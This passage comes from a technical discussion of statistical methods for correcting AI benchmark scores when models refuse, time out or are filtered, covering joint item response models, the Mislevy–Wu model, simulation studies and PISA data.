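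Both methods need data from many AI models. If every item has its own a, b, c and d, a joint model of MedQA's 1,273 questions has 5,093 parameters including ρ, far too many to estimate from the four AI models that Okonkwo and colleagues tested. Using the same c for all items leaves fewer parameters to estimate, as does taking a and b from a larger leaderboard.

Items that nearly every AI model answers cause another problem, because their column in R is almost all ones and the best-fitting d goes towards minus infinity. Such columns can also cause trouble in the table of marks. Qu and colleagues found that the standard package mirt, which uses EM, failed on four of their six leaderboard benchmarks despite having data from 2,211 AI models. They attribute such failures to near-constant or nearly identical columns.

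### Variants

The simplest variant uses one shared effect, θ, in the equations for both item scores and missingness. This is equivalent to setting ρ to 1 or −1, so ability fully determines response propensity. That describes AI refusals poorly. Refusal rates in *RefusalBench* ranged from almost zero to about 95%, and this variant would attribute that entire range to differences in ability.

Correlated effects avoid this by letting ρ take any value in between. Bacci and Bartolucci use a more flexible equation for the gaps, in which U is ability and V is an independent propensity:

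log-odds of R_j = 1: γ₁ⱼU + γ₂ⱼV − δⱼ

This δⱼ is an item parameter, not the sensitivity parameter of the previous section. The correlated version is a special case in which the weights on ability and V have the same ratio for every item. Any ξ with correlation ρ to θ can be written as ρθ + √(1 − ρ²) V, so ρ = 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.6 to 0.8. Bacci and Bartolucci let the ratio differ between items. A benchmark may need this if a long mathematics problem exhausts the token limit mainly for weak AI models, while a filter blocks a biology question regardless of the model's ability. Setting every γ₁ⱼ to zero makes the missing answers ignorable.

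Bacci and Bartolucci also replace the bell curve with latent classes, a small number of groups whose members share the same traits, as in the four-row table. The likelihood is then an exact sum. Latent classes suit AI models that fall into clusters, such as one provider's models behind the same filter. But the analyst has to choose the number of classes, and every model in a class gets the same estimate of ability. Bacci and Bartolucci applied the method to a 36-item university entrance test of logic, mathematics and verbal comprehension, where sorting applicants into groups was part of the purpose.

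In their later study of postponed exams, Bacci and colleagues give the missingness indicator a third value, "not applicable", for exams a student was never due to take. Such an exam drops out of both brackets of the likelihood. An evaluator can treat items never sent to the AI model the same way, such as those the stopping rule in *DISCERN* skipped. Bacci and colleagues' equations also allow several response propensities, so refusals and exhausted token limits could each have their own.

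The joint model can also include observed covariates. In *Nonignorable data in IRT models*, Glas, Pimentel and Lamers add them to the part that describes response propensity. For AI models, the provider is an obvious candidate, because *RefusalBench* found differences between providers.

Some variants drop the separate equation for missingness. *Modeling Nonignorable Missing Data With Item Response Theory (IRT)* compares the model with the extra dimension to one that groups test-takers within each country by how many items they omitted. The grouped model is a pattern-mixture model that reduces the missingness patterns to a few groups, and it is easier to fit. However, it treats two respondents who omitted the same number of items alike, even if one skipped items that everyone else answered.

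Finally, Guo and Xu let the answer itself, as well as the two traits, affect the chance that the answer is missing. This relaxes latent ignorability but adds another parameter that the observed answers do little to determine.

### From estimates to a corrected score

Once fitted, the joint model gives each AI model an estimated ability, which is enough for a ranking. To get a score in per cent, the evaluator keeps the observed marks and fills each gap with the predicted probability of a right answer:

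corrected score = [right answers observed + sum of P(Y_ij = 1 given θ_i) over missing items] / number of items

This estimates the third target quantity, accuracy had every item been answered. Consider again the AI model that answered seven of ten items and got five right. Suppose its estimated ability is 0.5, the three missing items have difficulties of 0, 1 and 2, and their discrimination is 1:

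| Missing item | Difficulty | θ − b | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 2 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The predictions sum to 1.18, so the corrected score is 6.18/10, or 61.8%. This is between raw accuracy (50%) and conditional accuracy (71.4%) because the missing items are fairly hard for this model but not impossible. The item difficulties are estimated from the results of AI models that did answer those items.

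Most of this correction comes from the ordinary item response model, which doesn't use the information in the gaps. Suppose the seven answered items each have a difficulty of −0.1 and a discrimination of 1. With ρ = 0, the most probable θ is about 0.5, which gives the 61.8% above. Now let ρ = 0.6, and suppose we know the AI model's response propensity to be −1. Among AI models with that propensity, ability has a mean of ρξ = −0.6 and a variance of 1 − ρ² = 0.64. The same marks then give a most probable θ of about 0.12, the predictions for the missing items sum to 0.95, and the score falls to 59.5%. The ordinary model therefore accounts for 9.6 points of the total correction from 71.4%, and the information in the gaps accounts for the other 2.3.

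With more answered items, the marks determine θ more precisely, and the gaps matter even less. The gaps matter most for an AI model that answered very few items, as Claude Fable 5 did on RareBench.

A corrected score also needs a margin of error. Even if θ were exactly 0.5, the number of right answers among the three missing items would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. Uncertainty about θ raises this to about 0.9, or 9 percentage points on a ten-item benchmark. Errors in the item difficulties and in ρ add further uncertainty. Treating the predictions as real marks would leave all of this uncertainty out of the margin of error.

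### Applications to AI

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted such a joint model to refusals or timeouts on an AI capability benchmark. Evaluators who check their handling of refusals usually vary a simpler rule for handling them. *GYROval*, for example, compares 48 versions of its analysis, none of which models the refusals.

Qu and colleagues come closest to this subject. They test an item response model on simulated gaps, but their likelihood includes only the observed marks and has no equation for R. Their missing-not-at-random simulation deletes every wrong answer to some items. The remaining marks on those items are all right, so we can't tell from them alone which AI models are better. We could tell from the gaps, because an AI model has a gap on those items exactly when its answer was wrong. Qu and colleagues still report accurate estimates, since the untouched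 items provide enough information about ability, but modeling R could have recovered the deleted information.

*Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the structure closest to the model above. It combines an item response model for the marks with a second model for the length of the chain of thought, the reasoning that an AI model writes before answering. Ability and a "speed" trait follow a bivariate normal distribution with an unknown correlation, as θ and ξ do above. Xu, Liu and colleagues fitted this joint model to results from more than 80 open models on four mathematics benchmarks, using a version of EM that uses random draws instead of a grid. On every benchmark, more able models wrote longer reasoning.

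This shows that several dozen AI models can be enough to fit the structure, which is encouraging for a joint model of answers and missingness. But a length in tokens gives far more information about each item than R, which is only 0 or 1, especially when R is almost always 1.

In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) model refusals with item response theory, though they use political statements instead of questions with right answers. They first fit a two-parameter model to whether an AI model declines to take a position, then a second model to how strongly it agrees when it takes one. Because the two stages don't share a likelihood, the refusals can't correct the estimates from the answers. The 630 responses to each statement also come from only six AI models, so they are much less informative about how models differ than responses from 630 models would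 be.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) tests whether one latent trait is enough to explain which requests AI models refuse on HarmBench, a safety benchmark where refusing is the desired result. It also fits alternatives with three and seven traits. A joint model with a single ξ assumes that one trait is enough, so an evaluator should run this kind of test before relying on such a model.

Outside benchmarks, *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) models how users come to rate only some of their conversations with an AI model, and uses this to correct the estimated quality. In this setting, whether a rating is missing depends on the user's choices as well as on the AI model.

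A first application to refusals would need data from many AI models that refuse at different rates, with the mark for each item, or the reason it is missing, recorded. Saban and colleagues' *GLOBEBENCH* data have the right form, but only four of the 20 AI models have any recorded refusals, so the other 16 would show almost nothing about how refusing relates to ability.

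## Which bias the joint model removes and which it leaves

A joint model of refusals could correct some errors in a benchmark score but not others. It depends on latent ignorability, the assumption that, once we know an AI model's ability θ and response propensity ξ, whether an answer is missing tells us nothing more about what the answer would have been. In symbols:

P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis, θ, ξ) = P(R | Y_obs, θ, ξ)

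Missing at random is the same condition without θ and ξ. Latent ignorability is weaker because it lets the gaps depend on these two unobserved traits. Most applications, including the joint model in the previous section, also assume that the gaps don't depend on the observed marks once the traits are known.

Suppose an evaluator could run one item 100 times on the same AI model and see every answer, including those the model withheld. The model's θ and ξ are the same on every run, so under latent ignorability it would answer equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. A model that declines when it is unsure breaks this assumption, and so does a filter that removes correct but dangerous answers.

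The assumption can also fail when a filter reads only the prompt. If the filter blocks biology questions and the AI model is unusually weak in biology, the model would have scored lower on the blocked questions than its overall ability would suggest, and a single θ cannot represent that weakness.

### Two biases

Missing answers can bias an estimate of ability in two ways. Between-model bias arises when weaker AI models answer fewer items and the analyst ignores this. Within-model bias arises when an AI model tends to skip the items it would get wrong.

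The joint model addresses between-model bias through the correlation ρ between θ and ξ. Bacci and Bartolucci analysed a university entrance test and found that the chance of answering depended significantly on ability for one group of items, mostly in mathematics, but only weakly for the logic and verbal items. They conclude that it is reasonable to penalise missing answers to the first group. Ignoring missing answers changed some applicants' ability class.

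Within-model bias is different. Suppose an AI model would get 60% of 1,000 equally hard items right. It answers 95% of the items it would get right and 50% of those it would get wrong:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 570 | 200 | 770 |
| Missing | 30 | 200 | 230 |
| All items | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Conditional accuracy is 570/770, or 74%, while accuracy on the missing items is 30/230, or 13%. The joint model estimates ability from the 770 observed marks. Since all the items are equally hard, it predicts 74% for the missing ones too, so its corrected score is 74%. Raw accuracy, at 57%, is much closer to the true 60%. If a rival answers everything and gets 70% right, the joint model wrongly ranks the rival second.

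Skipping multiplies the true odds of a right answer by the answer rate for items the model would get right, divided by the rate for items it would get wrong. Here the true odds are 600/400, or 1.5, and the ratio of the rates is 0.95/0.50, or 1.9, so the odds among answered items are 570/200, or 2.85. On the log-odds scale, the overestimate is ln 1.9, or about 0.64.

The shift is the same for items of different difficulty, provided the two answer rates are the same for every item. If all the AI models on a leaderboard skip equally selectively, the shift can be treated as part of the item difficulties, so every item looks easier by 0.64 and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can be wrong when some AI models skip more selectively than others.

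Xun and colleagues' exam questions without images give some evidence of such a gap. GPT-5 mini got about 62% right on those it answered and 25% on those it had refused. Part of this difference may arise because the refused questions were harder without their images. A joint model could adjust for that part if other AI models had answered the same questions without images, but it would still miss any extra weakness specific to GPT-5 mini.

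### The correction fades as items accumulate

Even the correction for between-model bias becomes small on a long benchmark. Suppose ρ = 0.5 and an AI model has ξ = −2, a lower propensity to answer than about 98% of AI models. Among models with that propensity, ability has mean ρξ = −1 and variance 1 − ρ² = 0.75. An analyst who ignores the missing answers would instead use the whole population's mean of 0 and variance of 1.

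Now suppose the marks alone give an ability estimate of 0.5. With n answered items, their statistical information is about n/4, because an item that the model has a 50% chance of getting right contributes 0.5 × 0.5. The final estimate is approximately a weighted average:

θ estimate = [(n/4) × 0.5 + mean/variance] / [n/4 + 1/variance]

| Answered items | Estimate ignoring gaps | Estimate using gaps | Difference |
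|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | −0.02 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.498 | 0.492 | 0.006 |

On an item of average difficulty, the correction lowers the predicted chance of success by about 9 percentage points with 10 answered items, but by about 0.1 points with 1,000. The within-model error of 0.64 in the earlier example doesn't shrink as the number of answered items grows, because additional items are skipped in the same selective way. With 1,000 answered items, this within-model error is about 100 times as large as the error that the joint model removes.

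The correction fades more slowly on easy benchmarks because each answer provides less information. Claude Fable 5's conditional accuracy on MedQA was 96.6%, and an answer at that accuracy provides about an eighth as much information as one on an item with a 50% chance of success.

Medical researchers have found the same pattern. In *The Effect of Follow-up Frequency in Data with Informative Dropout*, Geskus compared a joint model with a separate random-effects model using data from an HIV cohort. The separate model caused only minor bias in the population estimates, and its individual estimates differed from the joint model's only for people with incomplete follow-up. In simulations, the bias grew as visits became less frequent, but one extra measurement at the end of follow-up made visits every four years almost as good as visits every four months.

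### The Mislevy–Wu model

To correct within-model bias, the equation for R has to include the answer itself. The best-known model that does this is named after Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, who used Rubin's concepts to work out when omissions, time limits and examinees' choice of tasks are ignorable. In the notation used here, the model is

P(R_ij = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ξ_i − d_j − δY_ij)))

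As before, d is how hard it is to get an AI model to answer the item. The new term, δY, applies only when the answer would be right, since Y is otherwise 0. A negative δ means the model is more likely to answer items it would get right.

In the 1,000-item example, the odds of answering are 19 to 1 when the answer would be right and 1 to 1 when it would be wrong. This gives δ = −ln 19, or about −2.9. This is the same δ as the sensitivity parameter introduced with the bounds, except that ability and propensity are now held fixed. The earlier δ compared the odds of being right on missing items (0.15) with the odds on answered items (2.85), and their ratio is also 1 to 19.

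Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that a missing answer would have been right:

P(right, given missing) = (0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 13%

The corrected score matches the true figure only if δ is correct. Setting δ = 0 gives the ordinary joint model. Setting it to −10 makes the odds of answering about 22,000 times as high for right answers as for wrong ones, so the model treats almost every missing answer as wrong and the result is close to raw accuracy. In the example, the corrected score falls from 74% at δ = 0 to 69% at −1, 63% at −2, 60% at −3 and 57% at −10.

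The data may contain too little information to estimate δ well. Robitzsch (2023), in *Regularized Mislevy-Wu model for handling nonignorable missing item responses*, notes that the parameters for missingness are hard to estimate when few or a moderate number of answers are missing. He stabilises them with a penalty applied separately to multiple-choice and written-answer items. In his simulation, the penalty made the item parameter estimates more stable.

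### When the joint model is unbiased

In *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, Pohl and Becker (2020) tested three ways of handling missing answers on simulated exams: counting them as wrong, ignoring them, and fitting a joint model of the Holman–Glas type, which assumes latent ignorability. Each exam had 3,000 examinees and 32 items following the Rasch model, with about 10% or 30% of answers missing. They ran 500 replications of each condition in the first simulation.

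In that simulation, the chance of a gap depended only on whether the answer would have been right. The table gives the average error in mean ability, on the log-odds scale. We can also predict the error from the rule above, as the logarithm of the ratio of the two answer rates:

| Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Predicted error | Gaps ignored | Joint model | Gaps counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
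| 70% | 70% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.74 |
| 95% | 85% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.14 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| 85% | 55% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.44 | −0.38 |
| 100% | 40% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.00 |

The prediction is close in every row, and the joint model removes almost none of the error. Pohl and Becker fixed the average item difficulty at its true value, so the shift appears in the ability estimates instead of making the items look easier.

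In most of these conditions, the joint model did produce a warning sign, a high estimated correlation (ρ) between ability and response propensity. When only wrong answers were missing, ρ was 0.87 with 10% of answers missing and 0.92 with 30%. The simulation contained no separate response propensity, so the model had represented selective skipping as a trait that strong examinees have more of. An evaluator who finds a high ρ therefore shouldn't assume that the model has corrected the score.

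The scores can also be biased when ρ is low. In the condition with answer rates of 95% and 85%, the estimated ρ was only 0.09, even though the estimate of mean ability was too high by 0.11. Guo and Xu use this correlation to judge whether missing answers are ignorable, but here it would have given little sign of a problem.

In their second simulation, Pohl and Becker made gaps depend only on the examinee's propensity and the item. They used the parameters they had estimated from the last row of the table, so ability and propensity were very strongly correlated. The joint model was now unbiased, but ignoring the gaps raised the estimate of mean ability by only 0.04, so the model had little bias to correct. Counting the gaps as wrong lowered the estimate by 0.93.

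Even in this simulation, examinees omitted about 41% of the answers they would have got wrong and 25% of those they would have got right. Weaker examinees omitted more items, and harder items were omitted more often. A higher overall omission rate for would-be wrong answers therefore does not prove within-model bias.

Their third simulation combined both causes. With about 30% of answers missing and a medium effect of the answer itself, ignoring the gaps gave an error of 0.53. The joint model reduced this to 0.46, and counting gaps as wrong gave −0.35. Pohl and Becker advise using the joint model when gaps plausibly depend on propensity alone, and suggest ignoring them as a good alternative if the correlation with ability is below about 0.3. They recommend counting gaps as wrong only when every missing answer would have been wrong. They conclude that all three methods are biased if gaps depend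 on the answer in any other way.

Robitzsch (2021), in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, included the Mislevy–Wu model in a similar comparison. He simulated 1,500 examinees and 20 items, with a correlation of 0.5 between ability and propensity, and varied both δ and the share of missing answers. With 10% missing, the average errors in mean ability over 500 replications were:

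| Method | δ = −10 | δ = −3 | δ = −2 | δ = −1 | δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps counted as wrong | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.14 |
| Gaps ignored | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Joint model | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | Within 0.01 |
| Mislevy–Wu model | Within 0.01 | Within 0.01 | Within 0.01 | Within 0.01 | Within 0.01 |

The pattern matches Pohl and Becker's, although the sizes of the errors are not directly comparable because the two studies generate gaps and fix the ability scale differently. The joint model works when δ = 0, and counting gaps as wrong works when every missing answer would have been wrong. The two methods have about equal errors at δ = −1, and counting gaps as wrong is better at more negative values. With 30% of answers missing, the errors are equal at about δ = −2, so when many answers are missing, skipping has to be more selective before counting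 gaps as wrong becomes the better choice.

The joint model also underestimated how much examinees differ. With 30% missing and δ = −3, the estimated standard deviation of ability was 0.17 below the true value of 1. On a leaderboard, such an error would make AI models look more alike than they are.

Robitzsch generated the data from the Mislevy–Wu model, which gave that model an advantage. Even so, its error in the mean was 0.05 in the most extreme condition, with 30% missing and δ = −10. Its flexibility also makes its estimates less precise. With 30% missing and δ = 0, its total error (root mean square error) was 0.09, compared with 0.06 for the joint model. At δ = −2, however, its total error was 0.07, compared with 0.24 for the joint model.

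Robitzsch also tried multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values predicted from the other data. When he used both the other marks and the other missingness indicators as predictors, the errors were similar to those of the joint model. Like the joint model, this form of imputation has no term for the effect of an answer on whether it is missing.

Robitzsch argues that earlier studies rejected scoring missing answers as wrong because their simulations assumed that whether an answer was missing didn't depend on whether it would have been correct. A simulation in which only wrong answers go missing would instead favour that scoring method. Because each design favours the method that shares its assumption, a useful comparison has to include several designs.

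### Real omissions in PISA

Robitzsch then applied the methods to the 2018 PISA mathematics test, using data on 70 items from 167,092 students in 45 countries. Each student received 22 to 24 of the items. On average, 8.4% of answers were missing, ranging from 1.2% in Malaysia to 18.8% in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Students left 12.3% of written-answer items blank but only 2.3% of multiple-choice items.

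He fitted the models separately in each country and compared them using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A model that treats every missing answer as wrong did better than the joint model in 35 of the 45 countries. The Mislevy–Wu model did best in 44, and in 39 of those the preferred version had separate values of δ for the two item formats. But fit is limited evidence about why answers are missing, because models that assume different causes can fit equally well.

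The median δ was −2.61 for written answers and −0.48 for multiple choice. The odds of answering a written item were therefore about 14 times as high for students who would have got it right as for those who would have got it wrong. For multiple choice, they were only 1.6 times as high, probably because students who don't know the answer can guess. AI models might show a similar difference when they decline for lack of knowledge, but the guessing explanation doesn't apply to a safety filter that checks only the prompt.

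Robitzsch placed the results on a scale where the mean is 500 and the standard deviation is 100 across all the students in the study. A country's score therefore depends on how each method treats the other countries as well. Three examples show the differences:

| Country | Answers missing | Counted as wrong | Ignored | Joint model | Mislevy–Wu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 5.8% | 505.2 | 499.9 | 500.7 | 505.1 |
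| Italy | 12.4% | 492.0 | 494.7 | 494.4 | 490.1 |
| Sweden | 12.7% | 491.8 | 501.3 | 501.1 | 497.9 |

In all three countries, the joint model's mean is within one point of the mean calculated by ignoring missing answers. The two were generally this close, even though the median estimated correlation between ability and propensity was 0.46. A simpler method, which uses each student's share of missing answers to predict ability, gave similar country means. An evaluator who wants only the between-model correction could use that method instead of modelling every missingness indicator.

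The Mislevy–Wu results were generally closer to those from counting missing answers as wrong than to those from the joint model, as in Ireland and Italy. Sweden was an exception, perhaps because almost half of its missing answers were to items at the end of the test that students hadn't reached. Ireland's rank varied from 15th to 23rd across the 11 methods that Robitzsch compared in detail. A country's highest and lowest means differed by 5 points on average, more than twice the typical standard error from sampling students.

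The joint model made a similarly small correction in Italy's data from the 2012 test. Pohl and Becker analysed 2,616 students and 22 items, with 11.7% of answers missing. The estimated correlation between ability and response propensity was 0.61. Mean ability was 0.167 when they ignored missing answers, 0.145 with the joint model and −0.052 when they counted missing answers as wrong.

Robitzsch concludes that methods assuming latent ignorability should not be used to compare countries, partly because they fit worse and partly because countries could raise their scores by telling students to omit items they don't know. Pohl and Becker are less critical of the joint model. They consider it useful for detecting that missing answers are informative, but they want researchers to defend their assumption about why answers are missing. They also say that in practice analysts don't know how strongly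 an answer affects whether it is missing, and they recommend the Mislevy–Wu framework for sensitivity analysis.

### Hidden wrong answers in a simulated leaderboard

In the simulation where they deleted every wrong answer to randomly chosen items, Qu and colleagues used 1,000 AI models and 1,000 items by default. They drew the models' abilities from a standard normal distribution, generated the marks with a two-parameter model and repeated each design 50 times.

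The package mirt failed to produce estimates in any of these conditions. The paper's own method, cBMM, fits the same type of item response model with a different algorithm and still ranked the AI models accurately. But the simulation provides little evidence about within-model bias in a real leaderboard.

One reason is that Qu and colleagues use rank correlation to measure how accurate the ability estimates are. The deletion rule treats all AI models alike, so it can greatly change their scores without changing their order. On an affected item, every remaining mark is right, so the likelihood is highest when every AI model has a 100% chance of success. Suppose half the items are affected, and two AI models would get 60% and 40% of all items right. If the evaluator fills in the missing marks with predictions of 100%, their scores become 80% and 70%. The order is still correct, but both scores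 are too high and the difference between them has halved.

Qu and colleagues also report accurate estimates of the scores underlying the whole table. But they average the error over all the entries, so their result doesn't show how accurate the estimates are on the affected items alone. An evaluator who wants a corrected percentage needs to measure the error on those items separately.

The other reason is that AI models differ in how selectively they leave items unanswered. A more demanding simulation would delete wrong answers for some AI models and not others, since that is when within-model bias can change the ranking.

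### Hiding known answers

An evaluator can run this kind of test on real benchmark data before trusting a correction. The evaluator starts with AI models that answered every item, so their true scores are known, then hides some of the answers, applies each method to the rest and compares the corrected scores with the true ones. Real marks are better than simulated ones because they preserve features such as groups of closely related AI models and items that depend on the same skill.

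The answers should be hidden in several ways:

- at random
- by topic, using the refusal rates in the tested model's logs
- according to a response propensity that is correlated with ability
- according to whether the answer is right, for example by hiding 15% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, as Pohl and Becker did
- according to both propensity and the answer

Each version should hide about the same share of answers as are missing in the real data. The evaluator should repeat each version many times, because the result depends on which answers happen to be hidden. Hiding answers from only one AI model is also worthwhile, to see whether its rank changes.

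The expected results are easy to calculate for the earlier example, with 1,000 equally hard items, a true accuracy of 60% and 230 answers hidden. With this many items, the joint model's score is almost the same as conditional accuracy:

| Hidden answers | Raw accuracy | Joint model | Mislevy–Wu model with δ = −2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% of all answers, at random | 46% | 60% | 48% |
| 5% of right answers, 50% of wrong ones | 57% | 74% | 60% |
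| No right answers, 57.5% of wrong ones | 60% | 78% | 64% |

Each method recovers the true score in only one row. The Mislevy–Wu model with a fixed δ is off by at most 12 points, compared with 14 for raw accuracy and 18 for the joint model. An evaluator who cannot tell from the logs why answers are missing might therefore prefer the Mislevy–Wu model. If the evaluator can tell from the logs that a filter blocked items based on the prompt alone, the first row is more relevant and the joint model is the better choice.

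The comparison should cover rankings as well as average error, because a method may preserve the ranking while getting the scores wrong, as in Qu and colleagues' simulation. It should also include how often the method's 95% intervals contain the true score. With 1,000 items, an interval that allows only for sampling error would extend about 3 points either side of the estimate, so in the second row the joint model's interval would almost always miss 60%.

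This check shows how each method performs under a known cause of missingness, but not why the real answers are missing. Recovering some of those answers gives more direct evidence. For example, when Okonkwo and colleagues reworded their prompt, Fable 5 answered 104 of the rare-disease cases it had refused. An evaluator could fit the joint model to the original run, predict the marks on such cases and compare the predictions with the marks the new answers receive. If the predictions are consistently too high, the correction is probably too generous for the cases that are still missing, although those may differ from the recovered ones.

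## Checking whether the data can identify the model

A joint model produces a corrected score whether or not the data contain enough information to support one. With results from enough AI models, an evaluator can learn whether those that leave many items unanswered also do worse on the items they answer. But this doesn't show how they would have done on the missing items.

Take the invented leaderboard from earlier, where 54% of all items have a right answer, 24% have a wrong one and 22% have none. Let π₁ be the chance that an AI model answers an item it would get right, and π₀ the chance that it answers one it would get wrong. Every item belongs to one of these two kinds, so

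0.54/π₁ + 0.24/π₀ = 1

Chen and colleagues use a general form of this equation to describe everything the observed data imply about the missing values. It has two unknowns, so many pairs of values satisfy it:

| π₁ | π₀ | Accuracy on all items |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.52 | 54% |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 0.78 | 0.78 | 69% |
| 0.71 | 1.00 | 76% |

More items or more AI models would make the 54% and the 24% more precise, but there would still be only one equation.

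### Every such model has an equally good rival

*Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves a general version of this. For any model fitted to the data that treats answers as missing not at random, there is another that treats them as missing at random and fits the observed data exactly as well.

The proof splits the probability of the observed data into three factors:

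f(Y_obs, R) = f(R) × f(Y_obs given R) × Σ f(Y_mis given Y_obs, R)

The sum adds up the probabilities of all possible values of the missing marks, so it equals 1 whatever distribution it contains. An analyst can therefore replace that distribution without changing the fit. To get the missing-at-random counterpart, the analyst uses f(Y_mis given Y_obs), which predicts the missing marks from the observed ones and ignores the pattern of gaps.

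For example, suppose 1,000 AI models all answer item 1, and 300 of them leave item 2 unanswered:

| Item 1 | Item 2 right | Item 2 wrong | Item 2 missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Suppose a missing-not-at-random model fits all six counts and predicts that 60 of the 100 and 30 of the 200 would have got item 2 right. Accuracy on item 2 is then 55%. The counterpart also fits all six counts, but it assumes that AI models with the same mark on item 1 do equally well on item 2, whether or not they answered it. It predicts 80 of the 100 and 60 of the 200, which gives an accuracy of 60%.

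Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the theorem by estimating the share of people who would attend and vote yes in Slovenia's plebiscite on independence. They used a survey taken a month earlier, in which many people answered "don't know". Counting all the missing answers as no, and then all as yes, gave bounds of 69.4% and 90.4%. Nine related models of the missing answers gave estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%. Several of these models matched the observed counts perfectly but disagreed about the missing ones. Their missing-at-random counterparts all gave 89.2%. The plebiscite result was 88.5%.

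Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for a missing-at-random model as the main analysis. It is good evidence for that survey, but only because the plebiscite later revealed the answer. People undecided about independence also have little in common with a safety filter that blocks toxicology questions.

### What this means for shared random effects

The theorem also covers models in which shared random effects link the answers to which items are missing. *Generalized shared-parameter models and missingness at random* (Creemers, Hens and colleagues, 2011) describes how to construct the counterpart by averaging the shared effects out of the prediction for the missing values.

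In the earlier ten-item example, the joint model with ρ = 0.6 gave a corrected score of 59.5%. Its counterpart uses the same item parameters but predicts the three missing answers from the marks alone, which gives 61.8%. The observed data provide no basis for choosing between the two scores.

Fit statistics therefore can't show that a correction is right. The counterpart has the same parameters and likelihood as the original model, so the Bayesian information criterion can't separate the two either. The Mislevy–Wu model fitted best in nearly every country in Robitzsch's PISA study, but this showed only that it described the observed answers and gaps better than the other models he tried. A significance test of "missing at random" has the same weakness, because its result depends on the alternative model being correct.

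An evaluator can still have reasons to prefer the joint model, because its counterpart is often contrived. On a benchmark, the chance of a particular pattern of gaps would have to depend on exactly the marks observed in that pattern. Creemers and colleagues acknowledge that few modellers would choose some of these mechanisms for their own sake. But this preference comes from knowing how refusals and time limits work, and the evaluator should defend it on those grounds.

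*A sensitivity analysis approach for informative dropout using shared parameter models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2019) identifies the assumption that can't be checked from the data. A shared-parameter model estimates each patient's trend before dropout and assumes that it continues afterwards. Similarly, a joint model of a benchmark estimates θ from the answered items and assumes that the same θ applies to the missing ones.

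### What the normality assumption adds

The joint model draws θ and ξ from a bivariate normal distribution, so the average ability of AI models with propensity ξ is ρξ, a linear function of ξ. Suppose most AI models on a leaderboard have ξ between −1 and 2, and the estimated ρ is 0.5. For a heavily filtered AI model with ξ = −3, the expected ability is then −1.5, although the leaderboard has hardly any AI models with ξ that low.

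*Sensitivity analyses for data missing at random versus missing not at random*, a guide to analysing clinical trials, says that identifying Wu and Carroll's model depends on this kind of normality assumption, which nobody can test. It advises against basing conclusions on such models alone.

The relationship may not even be linear. Chen and colleagues cite a study of earnings in which people with very low and very high incomes were the least likely to report them. Benchmark data could show the same pattern if weak AI models run out of tokens and strong ones have strict filters. For example, three AI models with abilities of −1.5, 0 and 1.5 might answer 70%, 95% and 70% of items. The correlation between ability and the share answered would be zero, so a joint model would treat the missing answers as ignorable, even though they are strongly related to ability.

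### Why AI data are harder than school data

Each AI model provides one pair of values, θ and ξ, so the precision of ρ depends on the number of AI models. We can calculate an approximate 95% interval using Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). With N AI models, z has a standard error of about 1/√(N − 3). For an estimate of 0.5, this gives:

| AI models | 95% interval for ρ |
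|---|---|
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| 2,000 | 0.47 to 0.53 |

These intervals assume that θ and ξ are known exactly. A longer benchmark would measure both more precisely, but even an infinitely long one would leave the interval for ten AI models as wide as in the table. Running the same AI models again doesn't help much either. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* notes that repeated queries may reduce noise but do not add independent respondents. School studies rarely have this problem. The PISA data, for example, had thousands of students per country.

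Uncertainty about ρ matters less when the tested AI model has answered more items. In the earlier example, the AI model has ξ = −2 and its marks alone give an ability of 0.5. If it answered ten items, changing ρ from −0.19 to 0.86 lowers its estimated chance of getting an average item right from 61% to 30%. If it answered 1,000 items, the estimate stays between 61% and 62%. On a long benchmark, the serious uncertainty is about the missing items themselves, and a more precise ρ doesn't reduce it.

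When AI models are related, the effective sample is smaller than the number of models. Suppose a leaderboard has 50 AI models from five providers. In the extreme case where all of a provider's models have the same θ and ξ, there are only five independent pairs, and the interval for an estimate of 0.5 runs from −0.68 to 0.96. Real leaderboards fall somewhere between this case and full independence. *Joint Estimation* combines 6,544 entries from two leaderboards but warns that this is not the number of independently developed model families. In its plot of estimated ability against average score for one subject, high school government and politics, AI models derived from Mistral formed a visibly separate band.

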